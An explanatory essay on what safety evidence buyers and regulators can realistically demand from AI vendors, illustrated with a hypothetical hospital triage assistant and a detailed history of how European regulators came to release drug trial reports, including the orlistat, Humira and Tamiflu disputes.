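# What safety evidence buyers and regulators can realistically demand from AI vendors

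## What the vendor knows and the buyer does not

Safety evidence about an AI product is any information that bears on whether the product will do harm in use. It includes the data the product learned from, its test results, the failures people have reported, and how staff actually work with it. The buyer rarely has much of this evidence. The vendor, the firm that sells or licenses the product, has more but often withholds it as a trade secret. Buyers and the public authorities that oversee them still depend on it.

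Buyers may get little information from vendors even when they ask for it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks firms that want to sell to its members to complete the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 completed FactSheets. In 21 of them the vendor reported no performance results, and in 22 it gave little or nothing on training data, although the form has questions on both.

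### A hospital buys a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant, software that helps its emergency department decide which patients to see first. Arriving patients describe their symptoms on a tablet, and the assistant suggests to the nurse how urgent each case is. To interpret these descriptions, the assistant uses a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language). The vendor wrote the assistant but did not train the model, and pays a second firm, the model developer, for access to it. The hospital has a contract with the vendor but not with the developer.

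The hospital is hypothetical, but the arrangement is common. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that 85% of those had tools from a third-party developer. Many of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues studied had also built their products on someone else's model.

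The hospital has good reason to want evidence. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) was a blinded comparison of three models on respiratory questions. All three rated some cases as less urgent than they were, particularly acute and high-risk cases. The models also differed, so a good result for one is weak evidence about another, and the researchers called for a separate evaluation of each version.

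*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. The hospital's system is the language model plus the vendor's instructions to it, the screen the nurse looks at, and any filters and links to patient records the vendor has added. An evaluation is a structured test of either a model or a system. A developer may truthfully report that its model does well on medical exam questions, but the hospital will still not know whether the assistant, with this vendor's instructions, recognises a heart attack in a patient who complains of a sore jaw.

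### Who holds which evidence

Bengio and colleagues note that model developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but that much of this remains undisclosed. Developers have some legitimate reasons for withholding it, such as intellectual property, competition and security, but withholding it can also hide the use of unlicensed data. The vendor often knows as little about this as the hospital does. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe the training data of a model they rent, even if they were willing to. If the vendor has trained the model further, for example on recorded conversations between nurses and patients, it has records of that further training only.

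Test results are a more mixed case. The developer has tested the model, but if anyone has tested the assistant, it is the vendor. The hospital has no results until it runs a pilot. Even the complete test results would not be enough, because performance in tests is a poor guide to performance in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

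Incident logs, the records of what went wrong and when, are split among the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer. The hospital would know of its own near misses, the vendor would hear complaints from every hospital it sells to, and the developer would hear from vendors in many industries. The developer's records are valuable because a fault in a widely used model can turn up in every product built on it. If a bank's chatbot began to misread negations after a model update, the triage assistant might well do the same and read "no chest pain" as "chest pain". Neither the hospital nor its vendor would learn of the bank's problem unless the developer told them.

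Only the hospital knows how people use the assistant. It can find out whether nurses accept every suggestion on a busy night, or whether the tool does worse with patients who write in a second language. Developers cannot work this out in advance because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, some risks arise only once a model operates in a particular configuration and setting. So the buyer also holds evidence that the vendor and developer need, and it could use that evidence to bargain.

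No single party, then, has all the information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain that no one entity controls from end to end, and warns that a law assigning every duty to one party makes that party liable for things it does not know about. But one firm can fill several roles, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) observes, and a vendor that trained its own model has less excuse for not knowing about it.

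European law tries to make each party in the supply chain inform the next. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as a high-risk use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces what the Act requires for high-risk systems, using a tool that screens job applicants as its example. Applied to the hospital, these requirements mean that the model developer publishes a summary and gives the vendor specified information about the model, using a standard documentation form if it has signed the EU's code of practice. The vendor gives the hospital the software and instructions for use. The hospital keeps a human in charge and tells patients what part the assistant played in a decision. It must also be able to explain that decision if a patient asks, although it is further from the training records than the vendor or the developer. Anything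 further depends on what the firms agree in writing.

### Secrets, and four ways for evidence to travel

The legal meaning of "trade secret" is narrower than information a vendor would prefer not to disclose. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information qualifies if it meets three conditions: people in the relevant trade do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Most countries apply three similar conditions, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The directive does not override rules that require a firm to disclose trade secrets to the authorities or the public for reasons of public interest. Trade secret status gives a vendor a legal remedy against theft and leaks, but not a general right to refuse a regulator's questions.

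The UK government's guidance *Non-disclosure agreements* (2015) describes a non-disclosure agreement as a legal contract that "sets out how you share information or ideas in confidence". Such agreements are one of the usual steps firms take to keep information secret in the legal sense, so a vendor that shows a hospital its test results under one can still claim them as a trade secret. Secrecy is therefore a much weaker reason for refusing to show the hospital the results than for refusing to publish them.

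Publication is the most open of four ways evidence can leave a firm. If the vendor posts its test results, researchers and other hospitals can look for flaws in them, but so can competitors, and a vendor that expects this will write carefully. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret.

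Confidential disclosure means the vendor gives non-public material to a named recipient, who may use it but not publish it. The hospital's clinical safety officer or a regulator could read the incident log on these terms. Outsiders could not correct the reader's mistakes, however, because they cannot see the material.

When a vendor grants access for testing, the recipient produces its own evidence instead of receiving the vendor's. The hospital might run the assistant on a thousand old cases with known outcomes. How much such a test reveals depends on the depth and duration of the access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading models tend to get days of access when they need weeks.

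The last route is an auditor's opinion. An independent body examines the firm's records, technology and claims, and shares only its conclusion. Financial audits have long let people rely on a company's accounts without seeing its books. But the hospital's triage vendor relies on another company's model, and Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model underneath. A clean opinion on the vendor alone would therefore leave the hospital without enough assurance about that model, the part of the supply chain it sees least.

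### Three powers to extract it

Vendors seldom provide evidence through any of these routes unprompted. The hospital can refuse to buy, which requires no statute and works best before the contract is signed, but this gives most buyers little leverage. Public agencies often lack the expertise to evaluate what they purchase or to negotiate with large technology firms, as *Fairness Theatre* (2026) notes, and even where a contract grants them a right to audit, technical complexity and restricted access can make the right unusable. Refusal also puts less pressure on the model developer than on the vendor, because the vendor would lose a customer while the developer would be barely affected. Larger buyers, such as a national government that sets its own contract terms, can put pressure on companies further up the supply chain.

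A regulator may be able to refuse a licence to sell, as with medicines, so the vendor risks losing a whole market instead of one contract. Some AI products face a similar barrier. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* studied an English NHS programme in which suppliers could not bid to any hospital network until they had joined a national framework. To join, they had to show that they met the requirements of the medicines and devices regulator, among others.

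Courts and public authorities can also compel a firm to produce evidence, usually after a suspicion has arisen. A case in Texas resembles the invented one. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm, sold hospitals generative AI that summarises patient records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the firm's figures were probably inaccurate. They settled in September 2024 with no financial penalty, and Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its numbers. According to Healthcare Dive, the firm said that the investigation had covered extensive documentation of its risk classification, evidence and calculations.

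The hospitals got less than the state did. When Pieces uses such a metric in marketing, it must now either disclose how it defines and calculates the metric or hire an independent auditor, as Fox reported in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. It must also warn customers of known harmful uses. The state used its legal powers to get detailed records, and there is no sign that the four hospitals had obtained this material by bargaining, even as paying customers. But the state got the records only after the hospitals had started using the product.

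### When a demand is realistic

A buyer or regulator can put almost anything in a letter. Whether the demand is realistic depends on three tests, and it has to pass them all:

1. The evidence exists, or someone can produce it at a bearable cost.
2. The vendor would rather supply it than lose the sale or the licence.
3. The recipient can interpret the evidence and check it.

Some demands are too expensive to meet. Pieces advertised a rate of fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries. To confirm that by sampling, with 95% confidence, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. (As a rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* trials puts the true rate below roughly 3/*n*.) Confirming a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 summaries, which a group of hospitals could manage. Other demands fail because the methods to meet them don't exist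 yet. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, so if a hospital insists on such a guarantee, the vendor will either refuse or promise something it cannot support.

A vendor's willingness to share information depends heavily on who would see it and whether the law requires it. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they wrote to a government agency might reach competitors through public records law, and one described its methods as "our edge". The same vendor might show under a non-disclosure agreement, or to an auditor, what it would never put on a public form. Some vendors also see openness as good business; one said that sharing more had brought it more opportunity in state and local government. When the law compels disclosure, the vendor weighs disclosing against the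 penalty for refusing.

Buyers themselves are often the obstacle on the third test. Members of the NHS panels complained of too much documentation, some of it excessively technical, which according to the evaluation made them more likely to miss key details. Even a single number can mislead. One FactSheet gave "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data. In a waiting room where one patient in twenty is an emergency, an assistant that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate. The hospital needs to know the assistant's sensitivity, which is the share of true emergencies it catches, and how many false alarms it raises. Clinicians interviewed for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* wanted to know how good a tool is, what data went into it, how the vendor validated it and where its limits lie. Checking the answers is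 harder. In a poll of 25 US health system executives, covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* in August 2026, some found validation difficult when the AI sits inside a vendor's platform or when they cannot easily run it on their own data.

Suppose the invented hospital asks for a full list of the data that the language model learned from. The vendor does not have the list. The developer does, but it has little to lose by displeasing one hospital, and the hospital's staff could do almost nothing with the list. A more realistic request is to run the assistant on 3,000 of the hospital's own past cases before signing, with the exact model version on record. Nobody has that evidence yet, but producing it would take weeks and reveal none of the vendor's methods, and the hospital already knows what happened to those patients.

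Drug regulation is the natural comparison for demands for safety evidence from AI vendors, because drug companies also hold most of the safety evidence on their own products and have long called much of it commercially confidential. European regulators already received that evidence as a condition of the licence to sell, and they later released trial reports to outsiders over the industry's objections. Their experience shows both what disclosure can achieve and where it falls short.

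## How European regulators came to release drug trial reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union and already had the companies' trial results. The dispute, which lasted from 2007 to 2020, was over whether anyone outside the agency could read them.

The central document is the clinical study report, a company's full account of a single trial. It contains the protocol (the plan for who may take part, what doses they get and how the company will analyse the outcome), sample forms for recording each patient's results, the statistical methods, and tables that list data patient by patient. With its appendices, one report can run to thousands of pages. A journal article about the same trial has room for very little of this. In *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues (2012) describe a comparison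 by their own institute, IQWiG, which assesses treatments for Germany's public health insurance. Of the items the institute checked, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what side effects they had, the study reports gave complete information on 90% and journal articles on 46%.

Until 2010, EMA generally refused to release these reports. In March 2007, IQWiG asked EMA for the reports on Exubera, an inhaled insulin, after the manufacturer refused to provide them. EMA replied that it could release them only with the manufacturer's consent.

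The agency had this policy because it saw evaluating medicines as its own task, not one it shared with the public, and it published summaries to tell doctors and patients the outcome of its assessments. It also read TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, as requiring it to protect trial data that companies submit for approval. But a 2001 EU regulation gives citizens a right to documents that EU bodies hold. Under EMA's own rules for applying that regulation, the agency had to refuse a document if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest required release. Most of the later argument was about how much proof of commercial harm was enough, which neither the regulation nor the rules specified.

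### Three years for two anti-obesity drugs

Gøtzsche and Jørgensen (2011), of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, which reviews medical evidence, describe in *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency* how they tested the policy. On 29 June 2007 they asked EMA for the reports and protocols of 15 placebo-controlled trials of two anti-obesity drugs, rimonabant and orlistat. The published trials showed little weight loss, and some people on anti-obesity pills had died or become suicidal. The researchers wanted to know whether the results still held after accounting for the many patients with missing weight data, and whether the companies had published selectively.

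EMA refused in August, and again in September after the researchers appealed to its director. In October they complained to the European Ombudsman, P. Nikiforos Diamandouros. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU bodies and can recommend but not order a remedy. Over the next three years, EMA gave him four arguments for withholding the reports.

EMA's main objection was commercial harm. It said rivals could use the reports to start developing the same drug or a similar one, and to work out a company's long-term plans. When Diamandouros pressed the agency to define commercially confidential information, it named three kinds: research that a company has not yet patented, trade secrets about formulae and manufacturing, and business confidences such as marketing strategies. His staff inspected the files at the agency on 6 October 2009 and found none of the three. The reports did not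 give the composition of the drugs or say how to make them, and they contained no marketing or development strategy. The companies had also clearly patented both drugs before applying for a licence. Diamandouros applied a test from EU case law, which requires that disclosure "specifically and actually" undermine the interest in question, and that the risk be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. EMA had not met this test. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen added that unpublished results tend to be worse than published ones, so a rival who read them would be less likely to copy the drug.

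EMA's second argument was that no overriding public interest called for release, because the researchers had not shown that release would save lives. They replied that they could hardly prove this about documents they were not allowed to see, but pointed out that the number of patients in the main orlistat studies differed among the published articles, EMA's website and the US regulator's website. Diamandouros never ruled on this argument, or on the researchers' strongest moral claim, that secrecy leads to deaths. The public interest only has to outweigh commercial harm if there is some, and he had found none.

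The agency also argued that releasing the reports would be too much work. It said the papers on one of the drugs alone filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages, and staff would have to remove personal data from them. But the researchers had not asked for the whole application, and the Danish Medicines Agency had meanwhile sent them 56 reports on a third anti-obesity drug, 14,309 pages in all, without finding the job too large. The inspection showed that the seven orlistat trials took up only 33 volumes, but that the eight rimonabant trials ran to an estimated 4,000 to 26,000 pages each, so EMA's concern had some basis. Under case law, however, workload is an excuse only in exceptional cases, and Diamandouros thought the agency had not explained why the editing would be so hard.

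Finally, EMA claimed that the reports would be worthless to the researchers once staff had blacked out everything confidential or personal. This argument also failed. The reports identified patients by number, and no public information linked a number to a person. The only names were those of the study authors and lead investigators, which were separate from the other text and would be quick to remove.

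In January 2009 Diamandouros suggested a compromise in which EMA could let the researchers read the reports privately for their study, much as the European Investment Bank had once done with parts of an audit report. This solution would have exposed the companies least, but EMA turned it down. It had already told him that its rules gave no basis for a confidentiality agreement or for treating applicants differently according to their motives.

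In May 2010 Diamandouros issued a draft recommendation that EMA release the reports or give a convincing reason not to, and in June he publicly accused the agency of maladministration. On 31 August EMA agreed to release the reports, citing recent case law and saying that it now shared his reasoning. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen plainly think the publicity changed its position. They received the data on 1 February 2011. By their count, they had spent 1,028 days waiting for replies and 130 days preparing their own. While they waited, rimonabant was withdrawn from the European market on EMA's recommendation, and orlistat became available without a prescription.

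### From release on request to publication by default

EMA turned the concession into a general rule on 30 November 2010. Under its new document access policy, anyone could request a trial report once the agency had decided on the drug, according to Pharmafile's *EMA to widen public access to documents* (2010). Besides the anti-obesity case, pressure also came from a second request. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman applauds European Medicines Agency's adoption of new transparency policy* (2010) mentions an Irish citizen who had asked for reports of suspected side effects from an acne drug. EMA had refused that request too, and gave in during the same month.

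Within two years, senior regulators were defending the opposite of the old position. Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), five regulators from EMA and three national agencies, agreed with outside critics in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* that companies' trial data should not count as commercially confidential once the assessment is over. They still worried that someone might identify a patient in a trial of a very rare disease, and that independent researchers, who have careers to advance, could start a health scare with a careless or self-serving reanalysis. They also mentioned, in a single sentence, that competitors could misuse the data.

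Release on request worked, and it soon gave independent reviewers tens of thousands of pages on the flu drug Tamiflu. But it was slow, because someone has to know what to ask for and the agency has to go through the documents before sending them. In *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS*, the European Ombudsman considered a researcher's complaint about getting reports in batches and found the pace reasonable, since the request covered several tens of thousands of pages. Wieseler and colleagues had already proposed a simpler system in 2012, in which EMA would put every report on its website as soon as the drug was licensed.

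EMA adopted something close to this in October 2014. The policy, known as Policy 0070, applies to licence applications from 1 January 2015 onwards, and the first reports went online in October 2016. EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data* (2019), a lightly revised reissue, sets out how it works:

- The agency publishes the study reports, with their protocols and statistical methods, and the company's own summaries of them.
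- It does so after the decision on the licence, even if the answer was no or the company withdrew its application.
- A company that wants something blacked out proposes the redaction and justifies it. EMA then decides.
- Anyone can read the reports on screen after a simple registration, but people who want to download them must prove who they are.
- Every reader agrees not to use the reports to apply for a licence anywhere in the world.

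The policy treats clinical data as generally not commercially confidential. An annex lists exceptions a company may argue for, including details of its laboratory tests, advice from regulators outside the EU, and exploratory measurements that might reveal what it plans to study next. EMA left the release of individual patient data, the separate records of each participant, to a second phase and set no date for it.

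### Humira, and a settlement out of court

Between the two policies, AbbVie, which sells the drug Humira, went to court to stop EMA from releasing trial reports on it. Humira treats rheumatoid arthritis, Crohn's disease and several other inflammatory conditions, and according to press accounts it was the world's best-selling drug in 2014. In 2012 someone asked EMA for three of the drug's trial reports, and in January 2013 the agency agreed to release them. AbbVie asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision and to block the release in the meantime. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* describes what happened next.

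On 25 April 2013 the President of the General Court granted the block. He reasoned that no court had yet ruled on the principle of public access to trial reports, and that a judge hearing an urgent application should not be the first to do so. EMA appealed to the higher court, the Court of Justice, whose Vice-President overturned the order on 28 November. A company that wants an interim block must show that serious and irreparable damage is probable, and AbbVie had not done so. It would have to bring proof for each piece of information it considered confidential. The case then went back to the General Court's President, who was to examine whether EMA could release part of the reports.

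He never ruled on that. AbbVie had until then maintained that the reports were entirely confidential, but it now proposed specific redactions. EMA accepted some and rejected the rest, and in April 2014 it replaced its January 2013 decision with one that released the reports with the agreed redactions. The lawsuit ended without a judgment, so it remained unclear whether the original, much wider release had been lawful.

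Emily O'Reilly, who had succeeded Diamandouros as Ombudsman, had joined the court case to argue for disclosure. She now asked EMA for the agreed versions and had her staff compare them with the full text. She accepted the redactions that protected patients and those that hid the names of AbbVie's contractors. In October 2014 she sent the agency 75 questions about the rest.

The European Ombudsman's *Letter to the European Medicines Agency* (2014) contains those questions, and they show what a negotiated redaction can remove. In one report, a sentence said that patients on adalimumab, the active substance in Humira, "demonstrated a (redacted) greater (redacted) change" on a scale of bowel damage. Readers can see that the drug did better but not how AbbVie had qualified the claim. Elsewhere the text described a test but left out its result. All three reports were missing the sections on protocol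 changes, which matter because a company that alters its plan midway may be steering towards a better result. EMA explained that readers might misinterpret these sections, which is not a ground for refusal in EU law. Its letter to the person who requested the reports did not mention the cut. The reason for choosing a particular dose was also partly redacted, although much of the same information was legible in the next section.

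EMA's own staff had doubted the cuts. In internal emails, they described some of the hidden material as standard practice in trials and some of the statistical methods as commonly used. The agency accepted one cut because it "does not harm the understanding" of the report. O'Reilly answered that this was irrelevant, because the legal test is whether releasing the passage would do harm.

AbbVie's usual justification was that a passage concerned an ongoing development programme. O'Reilly agreed that such plans can be sensitive and that the public gains when companies develop new treatments. But she wrote that EMA should not take the company's word for it, because the company would then be judging its own claim. The agency needed enough detail to be satisfied that the programme existed and that the passage would reveal it. One of the reports dated from 2006, and she asked whether the development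 was still under way eight years later.

By the time EMA answered, it had already released much of the disputed text. A researcher had since asked for the same reports, and the agency had reviewed the redactions again. It had then released far fuller versions than the first requester received after a longer wait. These included testing methods, the reasons for the sample size, specific results and the protocol changes.

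In her decision of June 2016, O'Reilly still objected to four sets of redactions. One covered the lot numbers of the medicine used in the trials, although companies print lot numbers on every box they sell. Another covered figures on how different groups of patients had responded. EMA had redacted one table of these figures but released AbbVie's statement beside it that there were no clinically important differences between the groups. O'Reilly had seen the figures and thought they suggested otherwise for at least some groups. Without the table, outside readers could not check AbbVie's statement.

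She closed the inquiry broadly satisfied with EMA's progress, but proposed that each company file a schedule of which redacted information it will release later and what event will trigger the release, such as the publication of a journal article about the new use. An AI vendor that withholds test results because they concern an unreleased feature could similarly promise a buyer to release them when the feature ships.

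### What an objector has to prove

The settlement did not resolve the principle, which reached the Court of Justice in two later cases. In November 2015 EMA decided to give third parties partly redacted reports on two products: a trial report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for a very rare disease, and toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine made by MSD Animal Health and its affiliate Intervet. The companies sued, asking the courts to presume that such reports are confidential as a whole. They lost in the General Court in 2018 and appealed.

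Another pharmaceutical company had requested PTC's report, as Jacobacci's *CJEU, C-175/18 P* notes. This supported PTC's case, because industry's best argument against release is about competitors. Regulators rely on trial reports to license drugs, so a rival could download a report, submit it in a country that does little to protect such data, and win approval there using trials that somebody else had paid for.

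*Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) finds some empirical support for the worry. Research from 2013 found that most early requests to EMA for trial data came from drug companies, lawyers and consultants, not academics. After EMA opened its website, industry users told the agency in a survey that they used it partly to monitor competitors. Readers' promise is also hard to enforce, because a company that suspects misuse needs to know who downloaded its report, and EMA has historically declined to say. The promise also binds only the first reader, not the people to whom that reader passes a copy. None of this proves that anyone has obtained a licence with a copied report, which would be much more serious than monitoring competitors.

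For a few months the companies seemed likely to win. In September 2019 Gerard Hogan, an Advocate General (a member of the Court who proposes a ruling that the judges need not follow), advised the Court to side with them. According to Sidley's *Transparency vs. Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (2019), he thought the General Court had erred in law by denying that a general presumption of confidentiality applied and by holding that access would not compromise the companies' commercial interests. As the title of Kelly and Ewert's *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General* (2019) indicates, reports would have been presumed confidential, and anyone who wanted one would have had to argue against that presumption. The opinion alarmed campaigners, and HAI's *A busy week at the Court of Justice* recalls that it could have undone years of work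 towards openness.

The judges did not follow him and dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) lays out the four steps they took.

1. An EU body may presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, but it does not have to. It can always examine the documents one by one, which is what EMA had done.
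2. Whoever objects to release must explain how it could specifically and actually harm a protected interest. A general claim that somebody might misuse the data is not enough. The objector has to identify the passages and describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data, so that a court can see how harm would foreseeably follow.
3. The explanation has to reach the agency before it decides. The companies had brought witness statements to court afterwards, and these came too late, because a court judges the decision on what the agency knew when it made it.
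4. A separate exception protects decisions that an authority has yet to take. The companies said that early release would disturb future decisions on generic copies. But those would be different procedures, and the one for which the companies had submitted the reports was over.

According to IPKat's legal commentary *The right of the public to access documents* (2020), the Court corrected the lower court on one point, ruling that an objector need not show that the harm would be serious. So a company can protect even a small commercial interest if it can say precisely what the interest is and which lines would damage it if released. A vague fear of a large loss is not enough.

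This only partly answered the argument about approval elsewhere. According to IPKat, the courts gave two replies. The first was that EMA already withholds details of manufacturing and quality, so a rival would still have to develop its own product and run its own studies. The second was that the companies had a period of exclusive rights within the EU. Both replies are weaker for countries with lax rules, which industry had in mind. The argument failed because the companies had not substantiated it in time, and a company that prepared more thoroughly might do better with it for particular passages.

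EMA (2020) welcomed the judgments as confirmation of a citizen's right to these reports. That is fair, but because the presumption of secrecy is optional, the ruling mainly protects a regulator that wants to disclose. It would be less help against one that preferred not to, as EMA did until 2010.

### How much secrecy companies could justify

By then, EMA had been asking for reasons line by line for several years and had counted the results. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year of automatic publication. *Policy 0070 relaunch* (Quigley, 2023) gives the figures for COVID-19 medicines and vaccines, whose reports EMA kept publishing while the general policy was suspended. A procedure here is one application for a new drug or for a new use of an existing one.

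| | First year, 2016–17 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures published | 54 | 46 |
| Procedures in which the company claimed secrecy | 28 | 7 |
| Procedures in which EMA accepted a claim | 19 | 3 |
| Pages published | 1,308,244 | 206,771 |
| Pages with commercial redactions | 134 | 21 |
| Share of pages | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Ten years earlier, EMA had treated every page of such reports as confidential. Once companies had to give a reason for each redaction, about half of them requested no redactions in the first year, and the others made 454 claims. EMA accepted 24% of these. It rejected claims most often because the justification was insufficient (216 times) or the information was already public (172 times), and sometimes for both reasons. The second reason suggests that companies had not always checked what was already public.

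Of the claims that succeeded, about 60 concerned clinical matters, mostly details of laboratory methods and plans for future development, and 49 concerned the product itself, such as its exact composition or how the company makes it. EMA had described these kinds of information to Diamandouros as trade secrets. Trial reports do contain such secrets, but they take up very few pages.

The share of pages makes the policy look somewhat more open than it is. It counts a page of routine tables the same as a page of conclusions, and the Humira reports showed how much a reader can lose when two words are removed. The policy also covers only the clinical part of an application, so most manufacturing secrets were never among the pages counted. The 0.01% also excludes whatever companies remove or alter to protect patients' identities, which EMA counts separately.

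## What the released trial reports revealed, and where disclosure failed

Several research teams have compared trial reports, item by item, with what was already public about the same trials, and found that the reports contained much more, particularly on side effects. But many reports reached the people who wanted them years late or not at all, and commercial secrecy was only sometimes the reason.

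### Outcomes missing from the public record

The broadest comparison comes from IQWiG, the German institute that had once asked EMA for the Exubera reports. Its 2012 study dealt mainly with trial methods and headline results. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) examined the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as death, symptoms, quality of life and side effects. It covered 1,080 of these outcomes from 101 trials, with nearly 70,000 patients, for which manufacturers had given IQWiG full study reports. The researchers counted an outcome as completely reported if a reader had enough numbers to combine it with results from other trials, such as the number of patients in each group who had a given side effect. They then looked for the same outcomes in journal articles and public trial registries.

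| Outcomes with complete information | Study reports | Articles and registries combined |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,080 outcomes | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Adverse events of special interest for the disease | 84% | 27% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |

(An adverse event is any harm to a patient's health during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it.)

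Part of the gap arose because 15 of the 101 trials had no public account. But among the other 86, the study reports gave complete information on 87% of outcomes, compared with 45% for the public sources. The problem also persisted over time. Of the trials with reports from 2005 to 2010, 93% had a public account, but those accounts gave complete information on fewer than half of the outcomes. Requiring companies to publish every trial in a journal would therefore not have closed the gap.

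Manufacturers chose which reports to hand over, which weakens the sample. The institute never received a full report for 62% of the trials it had assessed, and nobody knows whether the missing reports would have looked better or worse. Wieseler and colleagues did not check how often the extra information would have changed the verdict on a drug.

A later comparison avoided the first problem by using reports from EMA's own website. In *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports*, Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron (2021) identified 42 randomised trials of 13 recent cancer drugs. They found full study reports for 37 and journal articles for 32. Every study report gave the number of patients who had at least one serious adverse event, but only half the articles did. The number of deaths due to adverse events appeared in 34 of the 37 reports and 12 of the 32 articles.

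The report and the article often gave different figures. In 18 of 20 trials, they differed on how many patients had stopped treatment because of adverse events. The mismatch alone does not show which figure is right, but someone who read only the article would not know that the report gave a different one.

The study reports had faults too. Only 10 of the 37 explained how deaths were attributed to an adverse event or to the cancer. The median report also appeared late, 4.3 years after the trial finished collecting its main data, which was about twice the delay for the median article.

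### Two readings of the orlistat trials

Peter Gøtzsche spent more than three years getting EMA to release the orlistat reports. Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche's *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers* (2016) used the reports on seven placebo-controlled trials with 4,225 participants. According to MedShadow's *Studies For Weight-Loss Drug Underreported Adverse Events*, the journal articles included between 3% and 33% of the adverse events in the reports.

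Some harms were missing from the study reports because investigators never recorded them. Orlistat investigators had instructions to record gastrointestinal side effects only if the patient found them "bothersome", although these are the best-known side effects of the drug, which acts on enzymes in the gut. Schroll and colleagues also found that patients on orlistat had adverse events on more days than patients on placebo, and that their events were more severe. Neither the study report nor the article mentioned this. A study report is the company's own account of its trial, so a reader also needs the protocol to see what the investigators did not count.

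Hodkinson, Gamble and Tudur Smith (2016) found less to worry about in a different set of orlistat trials. *Reporting of harms outcomes* compared articles on five trials with reports that the manufacturer, Roche, had supplied. For three of the trials, the article listed 5% or fewer of the types of adverse event, but all the missing ones were mild to moderate and unrelated to the drug. However, Roche had removed individual patients' safety data from the reports, so the researchers could not check how the investigators had classified each patient's events.

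Study reports reliably contain more harms than articles do, but the additional harms would not always change a prescription. The missing detail mattered a great deal for one widely stockpiled drug.

### Tamiflu, a stockpile bought on a summary

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, Roche's antiviral drug, and other governments had built up large stocks too. They wanted something that would keep people out of hospital until a vaccine was ready, and the US health department said Tamiflu would do so. The committee that advises on US flu policy, the Australian regulator and EMA all said it would reduce complications. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, trace most, and perhaps all, of these claims to a single 2003 article that pooled ten trials Roche had run in the late 1990s.

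The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew the same ten trials and reached a different conclusion. It required Tamiflu's label to state that the drug had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. Yet it never challenged its parent department, the health department, for going much further than the label. Although the FDA had assessed the evidence, another office spent the money based on a published summary, much as a hospital might buy an AI product based on the vendor's own description.

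Doshi and his co-authors were updating a Cochrane review of flu drugs. In December 2009, after they had questioned the claims in public, Roche promised to release full study reports on the ten trials within days. It then supplied about 3,200 pages, which were only parts of the reports. Over the next year and a half its reasons for withholding the rest kept changing:

- The reviewers had declined to sign a confidentiality agreement. (It would have bound them to keep secret the data and also the existence of the agreement.)
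- Some of the reviewers were unlikely to be independent.
- The reviewers already had all the detail they needed.
- Weighing benefits against risks was a job for regulators.

EMA sent the reviewers parts of its Tamiflu files in 2011. It could not release the full reports for at least 15 trials because it had never received them from Roche, apparently because it had not asked.

The reports were incomplete, but they revealed trials the reviewers had not known about and serious adverse events in trials whose published articles reported none. The reviewers concluded that the available evidence did not support the earlier claims of effectiveness.

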